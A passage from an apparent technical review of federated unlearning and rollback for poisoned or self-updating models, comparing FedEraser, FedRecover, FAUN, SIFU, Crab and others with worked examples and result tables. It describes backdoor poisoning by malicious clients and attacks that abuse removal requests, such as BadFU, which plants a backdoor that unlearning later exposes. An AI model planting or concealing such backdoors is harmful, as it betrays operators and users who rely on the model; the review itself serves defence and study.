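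In round 1, the clients send steps of 0.25, 0.25 and 3.25, so the weight rises to 1.25. That is above the value that suits the honest clients, so each of them sends −0.0625 in round 2 and −0.297 in round 3. The malicious client keeps pushing the weight up, and it ends at 2.891. The retrained reference, which uses only the two honest clients, ends at 0.578.

The operator might subtract the malicious client's share of every step from the final weight, which gives 2.891 − (3.25 + 2.938 + 2.703)/3 = −0.073. Or the operator might start again from 0 and replay the honest clients' stored steps, which gives 0.25 − 0.0625 − 0.297 = −0.109. Both results are further from the honest clients' value than the untrained model was. Two of the three stored honest steps are negative because they were countering the malicious client's updates, which are absent from the cleaned model.

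| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training, with the malicious client | 1.250 | 2.188 | 2.891 | 4.984 |
| Retrained reference | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.578 | 0.997 |
| Subtracting the malicious client's steps | 0.167 | 0.125 | −0.073 | −10.0 |
| Replaying the honest clients' steps | 0.250 | 0.188 | −0.109 | −15.0 |

The error keeps growing because the original training settles near 5, where the honest clients' updates and the malicious client's cancel out. From then on, each honest client sends a step of about −1 in every round, and the replay adds these steps without the malicious updates that had offset them.

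Real networks show the same failure to different degrees. When Cao and colleagues replayed the honest clients' stored updates without correction, the models did little better than random guessing. In their tests, a fifth of the clients were malicious and training ran for 1,000 or 2,000 rounds. Liu and colleagues removed one ordinary client out of 20, and uncorrected replay reached 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 57% for the retrained reference. The damage was probably milder because an ordinary client pulls the model less far from where the other clients' updates would take it.

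Some recent methods still use subtraction. *FedTrident* (2026), which protects a model that classifies road conditions, has the server keep one running total per client, which takes far less storage than a full log, and subtract a client's share if that client turns out to be malicious. The paper acknowledges that every global model affects the training that follows. In the example, subtraction after a single round gives 0.167 instead of the correct 0.25, so it may be tolerable if the server catches a client early. The error grows the longer the client has taken part.

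### FedEraser: old lengths, new directions

FedEraser goes through the saved rounds in order and builds a cleaned model as it goes. In each saved round, the server sends the current cleaned model to the remaining clients. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and returns a new update, û. The server keeps the direction of û but gives it the length of the update u that the same client sent in the original round:

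ũ = ‖u‖ · û / ‖û‖

It then averages the corrected updates ũ, weighted by each client's number of examples, adds the result to the cleaned model and moves on to the next saved round. (The formula Liu and colleagues print also divides by the number of remaining clients, which would make every step far too small, but they describe it as the ordinary weighted average.) The first saved round needs no correction, because the initial model contained nothing from the removed client. That client takes no part in the process, which is essential if it is malicious.

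In the example, round 1 gives 0.25 as before. In round 2, the stored honest step is −0.0625, but new training from 0.25 moves the weight up, so the corrected step is +0.0625 and the weight becomes 0.3125. In round 3, the corrected step is also upward, with the stored length of 0.297, and the weight ends at 0.609, close to the reference value of 0.578.

FedEraser saves time by repeating fewer rounds and doing less training in each one. Liu and colleagues stored updates from every second round and halved the clients' local training, which should make it about four times as fast as retraining. In tests with 20 clients and small networks, it was 3.4 times as fast on census records, 4.8 on handwritten digits, 4.1 on shopping histories and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, it took 751 seconds instead of 3,010 and reached 56.2% accuracy, about half a percentage point below the retrained model.

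In the same paper, Liu and colleagues separately tested how the number of clients affects FedEraser. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 32.4% with five clients and lower with 25. They do not explain why these results are so far below the 56.2% of the main experiment.

Keeping the old step lengths is a weakness when the removed client was an attacker. In the example, the honest clients' stored steps grow towards a length of 1 because they counteract the malicious client's. If FedEraser continues for 20 rounds, these long steps make the weight overshoot 1, and it ends up jumping between about 0.3 and 1.3. The method would do better at removing an ordinary client, which lengthens the others' steps much less.

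Jiang, Tong and colleagues (2024) introduced a later method, FedADP, in *Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation*. It corrects both the length and the direction of the stored updates by comparing them with new ones. To address the privacy risk of keeping a log, each client limits the length of its update and adds random noise before sending it, so the server never holds the exact values. The noise makes the model less accurate, so the server adjusts the amount from round to round according to how much the training loss has changed.

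### FedRecover: estimating what a client would have sent

FedEraser asks the remaining clients to train in every saved round. FedRecover, the method of Cao and colleagues, asks them much less often and has the server estimate the rest of their updates. It starts again from the initial model and goes through every round of the original training. For client i in round t, the estimate is

ĝᵢᵗ = gᵢᵗ + Hᵢᵗ (ŵₜ − wₜ)

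Here gᵢᵗ is the stored update, wₜ is the global model that the client received in round t, and ŵₜ is the recovered model in the same round. Hᵢᵗ is the client's Hessian, which describes how its gradient changes with the weights. FLDetector's formula is nearly the same, but it compares the models from two successive rounds, whereas FedRecover compares the original and recovered models from the same round. FedRecover also estimates a separate Hessian for each client. When Cao and colleagues tried a single shared Hessian instead, as in FLDetector, the recovered model could be almost as bad as random guessing.

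The server estimates the Hessian from a few rounds in which the client really does train on the recovered model. Each such round yields a pair of differences. Δw is the difference between the recovered model and the original one, and Δg is the difference between the client's new update and its stored one. L-BFGS, the algorithm that FLDetector also uses, turns the most recent pairs (two, in these experiments) into an estimate of H times any vector v. With a single pair, its formula is

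H v ≈ σ v − σ (Δw·v / Δw·Δw) Δw + (Δg·v / Δg·Δw) Δg, where σ = (Δg·Δw) / (Δw·Δw)

The first term represents the assumption that the gradient changes at the same rate, σ, in every direction. The second removes that assumption along Δw, the direction in which the server has a measurement, and the third adds that measurement.

Suppose a model has two weights and the client's true Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The server has seen Δw = (1, 0) and therefore Δg = (2, 1), which makes σ = 2. If v is (1, 0) again, the formula returns (2, 1), which is correct. If v is (0, 1), a direction in which the client never trained, the formula returns (1, 2.5), while the true answer is (1, 3). The estimates are therefore reliable along directions the server has measured and partly guesswork in others.

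The one-weight example has only one direction, so a single measurement is enough. In round 2, an honest client training on the recovered weight of 0.25 sends a step of +0.1875, compared with −0.0625 in the log. The weight is 1 lower and the step is 0.25 higher, so the step falls by 0.25 for every 1 that the weight rises. The server can now work out round 3 without the client. The original weight is 2.188 and the recovered weight is 0.438, so the server adds 0.25 × (2.188 − 0.438) = 0.438 to the stored step of −0.297 and gets +0.141. This brings the recovered weight to 0.578, which matches the reference value exactly because this client's steps change at the same rate everywhere. That is not true of a neural network.

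Cao and colleagues limit the estimation errors by having the clients train at four points in the recovery:

- Warm-up: all remaining clients train in each of the first 20 rounds, which gives the server its first pairs.
- Periodic correction: they train again in every tenth round, so the pairs stay up to date.
- Abnormality fixing: if any entry of an estimated update is larger than a threshold, the server discards the estimate and asks that client for the real update. The threshold comes from the log, and at most one entry in a million of the honest clients' stored updates exceeds it in any round.
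- Final tuning: all remaining clients train in the last five rounds, so the recovery does not end on an estimate.

In a training run of 2,000 rounds, this schedule requires 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds of real training, so it should save 88.9% of the rounds if abnormality fixing never happens. In one backdoor test, individual clients saved between 88.5% and 88.9%, so the server rarely needed to discard an estimate. Correcting less often than every ten rounds eventually raised the error rate. Final tuning seldom mattered, but on the shopping data it cut the error from 18% to 13%.

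In the backdoor test with 40 malicious clients, FedRecover cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1%, the same as full retraining, and saved the clients an average of 88% of the computation and communication that retraining required.

Retraining needs fewer rounds if each client does more local training per round. With 50 batches per round instead of one, retraining took 35% less communication than FedRecover, but more than 30 times as much computation by the clients. FedRecover saves less when the clients' data differ greatly, because more of its estimates look abnormal.

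FedRecover still matched retraining when the detector missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly removed up to half of the honest clients, except under plain averaging, where it did worse once at least 40% of the attackers went undetected. But the retraining used for comparison also included the missed attackers, so matching it does not mean that the poison was gone.

### What the error bound guarantees

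Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the recovered model can be from the retrained one. If wₜ* is the retrained model after t rounds, then

‖ŵₜ − wₜ*‖ ≤ ρᵗ ‖ŵ₀ − w₀*‖ + ηM · (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ), where ρ = √(1 − ημ)

Here η is the learning rate, M is the largest error in any estimated update, and μ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward. The first term comes from any difference between the two starting models, and it shrinks with every round because ρ is less than 1. The second term grows as estimation errors accumulate but levels off at ηM/(1 − ρ), which is close to 2M/μ when the learning rate is small. If the estimates are perfect, M is zero and the two models converge.

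The proof assumes plain averaging, no abnormality fixing and a detector that has found every malicious client. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction and a single lowest point. A neural network's loss instead has flat regions and many low points, and two training runs that start slightly apart can end in different ones. Cao and colleagues say that their assumptions may not hold for neural networks, and they rely on experiments for those models.

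If strong convexity held, an operator could exclude the malicious client, keep training without any log, and still get closer to the retrained reference in every round, at the rate ρ. The proof therefore covers the case in which forward coupling fades by itself, and gives no guarantee for a network in which a backdoor persists.

### Why the remaining clients must still take part

Both methods need clients that are still available and still have their data. FedEraser needs every remaining client in every saved round. *Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* (2026) uses the same approach for phones that share a base station, and treats the number of saved rounds as the minimum number of rounds for removal. FedRecover needs much less from clients, but the server cannot recover a client that never answers, because it would have the client's stored update and no way to measure its Hessian.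 Cao and colleagues suggest treating an honest client that leaves as if it were malicious, so the recovered model also loses that client's contribution.

A client that has stayed but changed its data causes a less obvious problem. If a phone's owner has deleted half of the photos since the original training, the new update will differ from the stored one because of the deletion as well as the change in the model. FedRecover would treat the whole difference as an effect of the model change, so its Hessian estimate would be wrong.

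PDLRecover, the decentralised method from Li and colleagues, hides the stored updates but still depends on the remaining clients. Like FedRecover, it has them compute exact updates at intervals and again at the end. A log can therefore reduce their work but cannot eliminate it.

### Starting from the poisoned model

Several newer methods repair the poisoned model directly instead of rebuilding it from the start, so the server doesn't need most of the log and can skip most of the rounds.

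FedUP, from Romandini and colleagues, needs only the weights that clients sent in the last round before removal. The server finds the large weights that differ most between malicious and honest clients, and sets them to zero in the global model. It zeroes weights only in selected layers, because doing so throughout the network would destabilise the model. The honest clients then train for a few more rounds to restore the model's performance. In tests with mislabelled data and with backdoors, this lowered accuracy on the malicious clients' data to the level of a retrained model. FedUP needs an honest majority, and the server must have already identified the attackers.

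Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, keep only the malicious clients' last ten updates. The server averages these, on the assumption that an attacker pushes in much the same direction every round. It then adjusts the average to make it as harmful as possible, within a limit, on a small set of clean examples. The aim is to move the model in the opposite direction for about ten rounds while the honest clients train as usual, followed by about 40 rounds of ordinary training. (The printed formula appears to have a sign error. It subtracts the attackers' gradients, as the original training did, and so would repeat their steps instead of reversing them.)

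If a client attacked early and then behaved normally, the FAUN method would not undo the attack, because it would reverse only the ten harmless updates in its window.

Zhao and colleagues compared FAUN with earlier methods on handwritten digits, with 20 clients, six of them malicious. The table gives accuracy after an untargeted attack, how often a test could tell that the malicious clients' data had been part of the training set (50% is guessing), and the results after a separate backdoor attack. The times are for the untargeted attack.

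| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Membership test | Triggered images still giving the attacker's answer | Accuracy after backdoor attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 51.9% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 58.2% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 790 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 69.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 57.9% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 376 s |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

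Every method removed the backdoor almost completely, so the methods differed mainly in how much they damaged the rest of the model. FedRecover lost more than seven points of ordinary accuracy, although Cao and colleagues had found it as accurate as retraining. The results may differ because clients in this test made five passes over their data per round, whereas those in Cao and colleagues' test processed a single batch. FedRecover's formula treats an update as a gradient at one model, but an update from five passes is quite different.

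The running times also need careful interpretation. FedRecover took nearly twice as long as retraining here, but it is designed to save work for the clients, and the simulated time probably includes the server's estimation as well. FedEraser's time is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues ran it for all 200 rounds, so it saved no time by skipping rounds, but its shorter local training should still have made it faster than retraining.

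*FedCARE* (2026), which proposes another recovery method, also reports lower accuracy for FedEraser, on both the removed client's data and the remaining clients' data, when clients' data differed. An operator who relies on the original papers' figures may therefore be too optimistic, although researchers proposing a new method have an interest in older ones performing badly.

FAUN also did well on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, an untargeted attack had cut accuracy to 31.3%, and FAUN restored it to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining. On news articles, where the trigger was a rare word, FAUN cut the backdoor's success rate from 44.2% to 2.7%, compared with 0.7% for retraining. But FAUN needs clean data. Cao and colleagues tested the simplest use of such data, continuing to train the poisoned model on it. This took about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover on handwritten digits, and did much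 worse when the clean examples had a different mix of digits from the clients' data.

### Checking that the influence is gone

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys ways to verify unlearning and sorts them into tests of the model's behaviour and tests of its weights. Liu and colleagues used both kinds on FedEraser.

Their main behavioural test was membership inference, in which a program guesses from a model's answers whether a record was in the training data. This works because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. On CIFAR-10, the program's F1 score for the removed client's records was 0.951 on the original model and 0.629 on the cleaned one, slightly below its score on the retrained reference. On census records, the scores were 0.714 for the original, 0.563 for the cleaned model and 0.571 for the reference. Across all four datasets, only about half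 of the records that the program identified as training data from the cleaned models were correct, so its guesses revealed little.

This is good evidence that FedEraser removed most traces in those tests, but the 69.3% in Zhao and colleagues' comparison suggests that it doesn't always do so. Membership inference also measures a privacy risk, so a model could pass the test and still contain a backdoor. The program checks the model's confidence about particular records, not its response to a trigger.

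To compare weights, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the last layer of the cleaned model and that of the retrained reference model, using census records. The angle averaged 4.0° for FedEraser and 10.6° for uncorrected replay. This measure is useful for ranking methods, but the angle alone is not enough to determine how much harmful behaviour is left.

Accuracy on the removed client's data is the simplest test of removal, but also the easiest to misread. Liu and colleagues treat lower accuracy on these data as a sign of better removal. When they saved updates from fewer rounds of training on the shopping data, FedEraser's accuracy on the removed client's records rose from 81.3% to 93.7%, and they suggest that some of the client's influence remained. But accuracy on the general test set rose almost as much, from 80.1% to 92.1%, so most of the change probably came from a general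 improvement in the model.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, explain why low accuracy on a removed client's data is the wrong goal. Clients' data overlap, so a model retrained without one client still gets many of that client's examples right because it learned the same patterns from others. In the bird experiment described earlier, the model trained without the client's images still classified 68% of them correctly. An unlearning method that pushed this accuracy to zero would destroy knowledge that other clients had supplied, and would do the most harm to clients whose data resembled the removed client's.

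Wei and colleagues describe what should be removed as I(Φ; D_u | D_r), the information that the removed data D_u give about the model Φ when the remaining data D_r are already known. They estimate this for individual examples by looking for ones that the model gets right only because it memorised them. Their method, FedMemPrune, resets the weights that seem to hold such memories and leaves the shared patterns alone. This suits privacy requests better than poisoning, because an operator dealing with a backdoor still needs to know which examples to test, even though the backdoor counts as unique information that only the malicious client teaches.

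The main gap between these experiments and practice is that the researchers planted every backdoor themselves and so knew the trigger, which an operator usually does not.

A model retrained from scratch, the usual reference, can fail for a related reason. If the operator has identified only part of the poisoned data, retraining on the rest teaches the model the trigger again. Schoepf and Foster (2024) study this case in *Potion* and propose a method that removes the trigger using only the known poisoned examples. They report that it reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method. Their work concerns centralised training, but the same problem arises in federated learning whenever a detector misses some of the attackers.

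Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, point out that a client that asks to be removed has no reliable way to check that it happened. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) proposes a check, along with a recalibration method that runs two to three times as fast as retraining. During training, the client prepares a fingerprint from its own gradients. After removal, it queries the cleaned model with marked data and calculates how much of the fingerprint's influence remains. Removal counts as successful if the result is below a threshold. This can help a hospital that wants to withdraw from a project, but it doesn't help when the client being removed is an attacker, who would have no reason to prepare an honest fingerprint or report the result truthfully.

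### Attacks on the removal step

A server that removes contributions on request gives clients a new way to change the model. *BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client can behave normally during training, then leave the model with a backdoor by asking the server to forget part of its data. The forgotten data had been hiding the effect of the rest. The updates sent during training look ordinary, so a detector that inspects them has little to find.

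Better unlearning does not prevent this. Lu and colleagues consider both full retraining and approximate methods. Retraining after such a request leaves out only the data that hid the backdoor, so the harmful data stay in the training set. An unlearning method that perfectly matched the retrained model would therefore reproduce the backdoor. An operator can reduce the risk by removing a suspicious client's whole contribution, not only the data it asks to have removed, and by testing the model after a removal as thoroughly as after any other update.

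*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a client can use removal requests to harm others. In its example, several banks train a credit-rating model together, and one bank words its removal requests so that the model forgets more than it should, which lowers the rating of another bank's customer. The attack succeeded 80% of the time when only 0.3% of the requests were malicious. These requests produced much larger updates than normal in the first rounds of removal, so the proposed defence has the server shrink those updates.

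Other attackers may only want to waste the operator's resources. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed, for ordinary machine learning, that users can choose training data that make a later removal slow and computationally intensive, if the amount of work the unlearning method does depends on the data. FedRecover's workload also depends on the data, because the server asks clients for more computation whenever its estimates look abnormal. Romandini and colleagues consider a simpler attack, in which malicious clients repeatedly trigger the removal procedure so that training never stabilizes. FedUP therefore limits how often removal can run, but this may delay the removal of a client that really is malicious.

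## Returning to an earlier checkpoint

FedEraser and FedRecover rebuild the model round by round from stored updates. A server that has saved its global models can more simply restore an old one and continue training without the malicious client. Choosing the latest clean checkpoint is hard because the server rarely knows when the poisoning began. Jiang and colleagues, who developed Crab, point out that an attack can plant a backdoor within a few rounds and that the backdoor can last for many more.

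The server can't count on later training to remove poison that a checkpoint still contains. Suppose a linear model has two weights, and the removed client's data affect only the second while everyone else's affect only the first. Further training without that client never changes the second weight, so the value the client gave it remains. *SIFU* (Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues, 2024) shows this in general for linear regression with more weights than examples. Its method returns to a checkpoint chosen by measuring each client's influence.

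### Measuring influence instead of dating the attack

The ideal measure of client c's influence after t rounds is the distance between the actual global model and the one that training would have produced without c. Computing that would take a full retraining. The server can, however, compute Δ_c(s), the distance between round s's combined update and the combined update it would have had without c. Fraboni and colleagues prove that the true distance is never more than

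Ψ_c(t) = Σₛ B^(K(t−s−1)) · Δ_c(s)

where s runs over the rounds before t and K is the number of training steps each client takes per round. B describes what one training step does to a gap between two models. If the loss is strongly convex, B is below 1 and old influence fades. If the loss is convex, B is 1. For any other smooth loss, B is 1 + ηβ, where η is the learning rate and β limits how fast the gradient can change, so old influence may grow.

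In the one-weight example with two honest clients and one malicious client, the malicious client shifts the combined update by exactly 1 in every round. Each step shrinks a gap to 0.75 of its size, and the formula is exact with B = 0.75.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance from the retrained reference | 1.00 | 2.31 | 3.99 |
| Bound with B = 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.31 | 3.99 |
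| Bound with B = 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 20.0 |
| Bound with B = 1.1 | 1.00 | 3.31 | 57.3 |

Neural networks fall under the last case, where the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. With a learning rate of 0.01, five steps per round and β = 1, the formula multiplies a contribution from the first round by about 20,000 after 200 rounds. Fraboni and colleagues therefore set B = 1 for networks too. They measured the true distance in many training runs, and the bound held in all of them. The guarantee for networks therefore rests on those tests, not on the proof. The proof also assumes every client takes part in every round, whereas the experiments sampled 5 to 20 of 100 clients.

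The proof uses the smoothness assumption only for the remaining clients' training, so the bound holds even if the removed client sent arbitrary values, as it might in a poisoning attack.

### Adding noise to what remains

A small influence is still an influence, so the server adds random noise to every weight of the chosen model. The aim is that nobody who inspects the result could tell whether the client had ever taken part. Let w be the chosen model, w⁻ᶜ the model without client c, f the step that adds noise, and S any set of possible results. The guarantee is

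P(f(w) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(f(w⁻ᶜ) ∈ S) + δ

and the same with w and w⁻ᶜ exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ make it stricter. According to the theorem that Fraboni and colleagues use, normally distributed noise is enough if its standard deviation σ is at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Ψ/ε. The operator chooses ε, δ and σ, which together fix the largest acceptable influence, Ψ*. The server then returns to the latest global model at which the client's bound is no more than Ψ*, adds the noise, and has the remaining clients train from there.

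The experiments used ε = 10, δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, which gives Ψ* of about 0.16. This privacy guarantee is weak, because some results could be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely with the client as without it. The theorem behind the noise formula also covers only ε below 1. At ε = 10, an exact calculation for this much noise gives a δ of about 0.04 instead of 0.01.

The method needs little storage. With B = 1, a client's bound never falls, so once it passes Ψ* the server can stop tracking that client and keep one saved model for it. For 100 clients and a million weights, that is at most 0.4 GB, compared with 8 GB for every global model over 2,000 rounds. A client can compute its own Δ from the weights it sent and the new global model, so the method could run alongside secure aggregation, but a malicious client could report a Δ that is too low.

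Two other features limit SIFU's use against attackers. First, SIFU counts all influence, harmful or not. If client C behaved honestly until round 120 but its ordinary updates had used up the allowance by round 40, the server would discard 80 clean rounds. Second, the guarantee applies to each client separately. When several clients leave together, the server uses the largest of their individual bounds, but ten attackers pushing in the same direction can have about ten times the influence of one.

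### Successive requests and results

After one removal, the model's history consists of the old rounds up to the checkpoint followed by the new ones. Suppose the first request sends the server back to round 80, and it then trains for 100 more rounds. To remove a second client, the server adds up that client's influence along this new 180-round history. If the bound passes Ψ* after round 130, the server resumes from round 130, and the noise it added at round 80 still covers the first client. If the bound passes Ψ* after round 60, the server goes back to round 60, where the first client's influence was smaller than at round 80, so the fresh noise covers both clients.

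Fraboni and colleagues tested this on five image datasets with 100 clients, removing ten clients at a time in three successive requests. On average, SIFU reached the target accuracy 52% faster than full retraining, measured in rounds, while FedEraser needed 12% more rounds than retraining. The cleaned models were slightly more accurate on the removed clients' data than the retrained ones, which suggests that a little of those clients' influence remained. Adding noise to the final model without rolling back required so much noise that the model never reached the target. When the noise was very small, the server had to return to the initial model, which amounts to full retraining.

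The researchers also marked clients' images by setting ten pixels to the maximum value. They measured accuracy on the removed clients' data and got results similar to those without the marks. They didn't pair the marks with a label chosen by an attacker, so the test doesn't show whether SIFU removes a backdoor.

### Accepting a slightly affected model

Crab compares the malicious clients' influence with that of the honest clients instead of with a fixed limit. For each saved round, the server computes how much the combined result changes when it leaves out the malicious clients, and it adds these changes up. It returns to the latest saved model for which

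influence of malicious clients so far ≤ β × influence of honest clients so far

Here the operator chooses β, which is unrelated to the β in SIFU's bound. Crab adds no noise. The honest clients then recalibrate the later saved rounds, much as in FedEraser. Jiang and colleagues chose β = 0.3 because accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.5% when β rose from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.9, accuracy fluctuated and fell clearly.

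This sum can be too low because Crab counts a malicious client as having no influence in any round where it didn't store that client's update. The server may then return to a model that malicious clients have influenced more than the rule allows.

In the experiments, with 20 clients and 40 rounds, Crab returned to the fifth, sixth or seventh round when few clients were malicious, and to the second or third when half were. Starting from these rounds instead of the beginning therefore saved only a few rounds, and most of the saving came from skipping the 40% of rounds that Crab doesn't store. Each recovery round took less time than a retraining round, 0.68 seconds instead of 1.47 on handwritten digits and 11.6 instead of 12.1 on CIFAR-10. Together, these figures imply that Crab was at least four times as fast as retraining on digits and about twice as fast on CIFAR-10. In Zhao and colleagues'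 comparison, it was only slightly faster than retraining.

Crab's faster recovery also left the model less accurate than retraining did. With half the clients planting a backdoor, accuracy on digits fell to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, and retraining raised it to 93.3%.

Jiang and colleagues call the recovery certified because they prove a limit on the distance between Crab's model and one trained from scratch. The limit assumes a smooth loss and bounded gradients. But the proof starts the "from scratch" model from the same checkpoint as Crab's, so any poison in that checkpoint is in both models and the certificate doesn't rule it out. The proof also adds up how far each model can move from the shared starting point, so the limit grows with every round and gives little assurance that the two models end up close together.

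### Finding the first bad update

Like a federated server, the operator of a self-updating model can restore a saved version without help from clients. But the operator can't use influence to choose the version. All the updates have one author, so leaving out that author's updates leaves none, and the bound would only measure how far the model has moved from its original weights. The operator has to find the first bad update instead.

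Programmers use binary search to solve the same problem when a program breaks after many code changes. Suppose the original model passes a test and version 300 fails it. The operator tests version 150. If it passes, the fault appeared later, so the operator tests version 225, and if that fails, version 187. Each test halves the range, so nine tests are enough for 300 updates and ten for 1,000. The operator then restores the version just before the first one that fails. The operator must use the same test throughout and have either a saved copy of every version or a chain of stored differences from which to rebuild it.

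The search can go wrong in several ways:

- No test shows the fault. An operator who has seen a strange answer can reuse the input that produced it, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger passes everywhere.
- The fault comes and goes. Suppose update 40 plants a backdoor, update 120 happens to mask it and update 201 exposes it again. Version 150 passes, so the search moves to later versions and blames update 201. Restoring version 200 leaves the backdoor in place. Testing a few versions from before the suspected update would reveal this.
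- There is no single bad update. SEAL lost old knowledge gradually, and a search would find only the version at which the loss crossed whatever threshold the operator had set.
- The test is unreliable. If each result is wrong 5% of the time, all nine are right only 63% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises this to about 94%.
- The cause comes before the symptom. An update can leave the answers unchanged but alter the training data that the model writes next. The first failing version then contains the update that revealed the fault, and the version before it still contains the cause.

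### A change that the operator can subtract

Restoring a version is only exact if the saved copy is. One way to guarantee this is never to alter the shipped weights at all. *In-Cell Learning* does this for models that developers release in 4-bit form, where each weight is one of 16 codes and every block of 64 weights shares a scale. A code stands for a whole interval of values, or cell, because every value in it rounds to the same code. Training may move a weight only within its cell:

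W = Ŵ + M · tanh(s · BAᵀ)

Here Ŵ is the stored value, M is the distance from it to the nearer edge of the cell, s is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices like those of a LoRA adapter. Only B and A change in training. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no training step can push a weight out of its cell. If a stored value is 0.50 and its cell runs from 0.44 to 0.54, M is 0.04 and the weight in use stays between 0.46 and 0.54.

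The update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models with 27 to 31 billion weights, so deleting it restores the shipped model exactly. The same is true of an ordinary LoRA adapter that hasn't been merged into the weights. The cells add a check that an outsider can run: rounding every weight in use with the shipped scales must give back the shipped codes.

A single update taught published 4-bit versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models 83–99% of a set of real facts. Repeated updates did worse. When the researchers wrote four sets of 500 invented facts, one after another, into a model with 1.7 billion weights, it learned 50.9% of the first set but only 29.7% of the fourth. After the fourth update, it remembered 15.7% of the first set. Each update started from the weights the last one left, which shrank the room for new facts by about 17.5% each time. If learning kept falling at that rate,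 the model could learn about 1,450 facts in total, however many updates followed.

Lack of room only partly explains the decline in learning. In a control where every update could use the whole cell again, the share learned still fell from 54.6% to 27.1% over six updates, compared with 54.8% to 18.2% in the normal procedure. Repeating earlier material did more to reduce forgetting. When half of each update's training text came from earlier sets, the model kept 84.8% of what it had learned from the first set after five further updates, compared with 19.3% without the repetition.

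An operator can restore the room by rounding the current weights into a new 4-bit file. With the main training settings, this changed 19–35% of the codes and lowered scores on four standard benchmarks by an average of 0.8 points. Deleting a later update then returns the model only to the new file, so the operator must also keep the original file. Returning to a point between two updates requires a copy saved at that point.

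The check does not test the model's behaviour, and *In-Cell Learning* states that "a harmful residual is exactly as harmful as a harmful fine-tune". In two sequences, one weight in 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update. The experiments taught the model only facts, in sequences of at most six updates, and the operator chose every update. The software measured the model's abilities between updates, but the results never triggered a rollback. The research version runs at about half the speed of the original model.

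### Separate working and committed versions

*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a small network that adds units to itself as it learns and that a large language model can teach through a set of tools. All training and growth take place in a working version, while users get answers from a committed version. A candidate can replace the committed version only if it scores strictly higher on recent labelled examples that the system never trains on. The operator can discard the working version at any time or reactivate an earlier committed version, which the system restores byte for byte.

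Each version also has its own store of training data, and the system trains every candidate from scratch on its own store. A rejected candidate's data therefore stay in that candidate's folder, and restoring a version restores its data too, unlike with the recipe archive of Cheong and colleagues. Because candidates don't inherit weights from one another, faults in one version can't carry over to the next through the weights.

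Training from scratch takes little compute here because Xie's models are only kilobytes in size, but it would take far too much for a model with billions of weights. Xie does not claim a limit on forgetting. The test uses recent examples, so a candidate could win on them and still lose an older skill. The design also assumes an operator that may be careless but is not hostile, so it would not contain an agent that deliberately tampered with the test examples or the version records.

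Rolling back can also restore a model that no longer fits its task. Xie's system compares the active version's score on recent examples with its score when it entered service, and requests new teaching if the score has dropped too far.

### What restoring the weights leaves in place

Rolling back a model does not undo the effects of its earlier outputs. If a faulty guardrail let harmful messages through for a week, people have already read them. If a coding agent wrote insecure code, that code stays in the program until someone finds and fixes it. If the log links each answer to a hash of the weights that produced it, the operator can list every answer from the bad versions and review those that matter.

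Data that the model wrote or selected can also bring the fault back. When the operator restores earlier weights, training text, notes, documents in a search index and examples that the model selected, as in SESG, stay as they are unless the operator restores them too. SoftModel's separate stores deal with this for training data, but not for files the model wrote elsewhere.

A rollback also does not change copies that have already left the operator's control. In federated learning, every client that took part since the attack may still have a poisoned model on its device. Language models spread further: the survey of industrial models by Jiang and colleagues describes companies adapting general models to an industry and then adapting those again for particular applications. Developers also train models on text that other models generated, which can carry a fault into a model that shares no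 weights with the original. Each of these copies and derived models needs to be tested and rolled back separately, so the operator needs a record of where every version went.

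## Removing one self-written update after later ones were built on it

If update 120 of 300 proves harmful, the operator may want to remove it and keep the 180 that followed, which a rollback would discard. FedEraser and FedRecover need help from the remaining clients, and a self-updating model has no clients. Unlike a federated server, though, its operator usually still has the training data. Cao and colleagues ruled out several ordinary unlearning methods for federated learning because those methods need the clients' private data.

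### Subtracting the logged change

The simplest method is to take the logged change back out of the final weights. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, did this for a single model that trained in small batches. They had in mind people who ask a company to delete their data under EU privacy law. During training, the operator records which examples were in which batch and how each batch changed the weights. To forget some examples, the operator subtracts the changes Δ_b from every batch b that contained them:

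w′ = w − Σ_b Δ_b

In a test on photographs in 100 classes, a membership inference program recognised 97% of the targeted training examples before the subtraction and none after it, without any further training. Accuracy on other data stayed close to its old level when the operator removed 1% of the batches or fewer, but fell quickly beyond that. When the operator removed about 6%, the model needed a little more training to recover.

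Graves and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting logged updates does not produce the same model as never training on the removed batches. The two differ because later updates were computed from weights that already included the removed ones. The error is small when the operator removes a few tiny steps out of thousands. A self-written update is often a whole fine-tuning run, so removing one can cause a much larger error.

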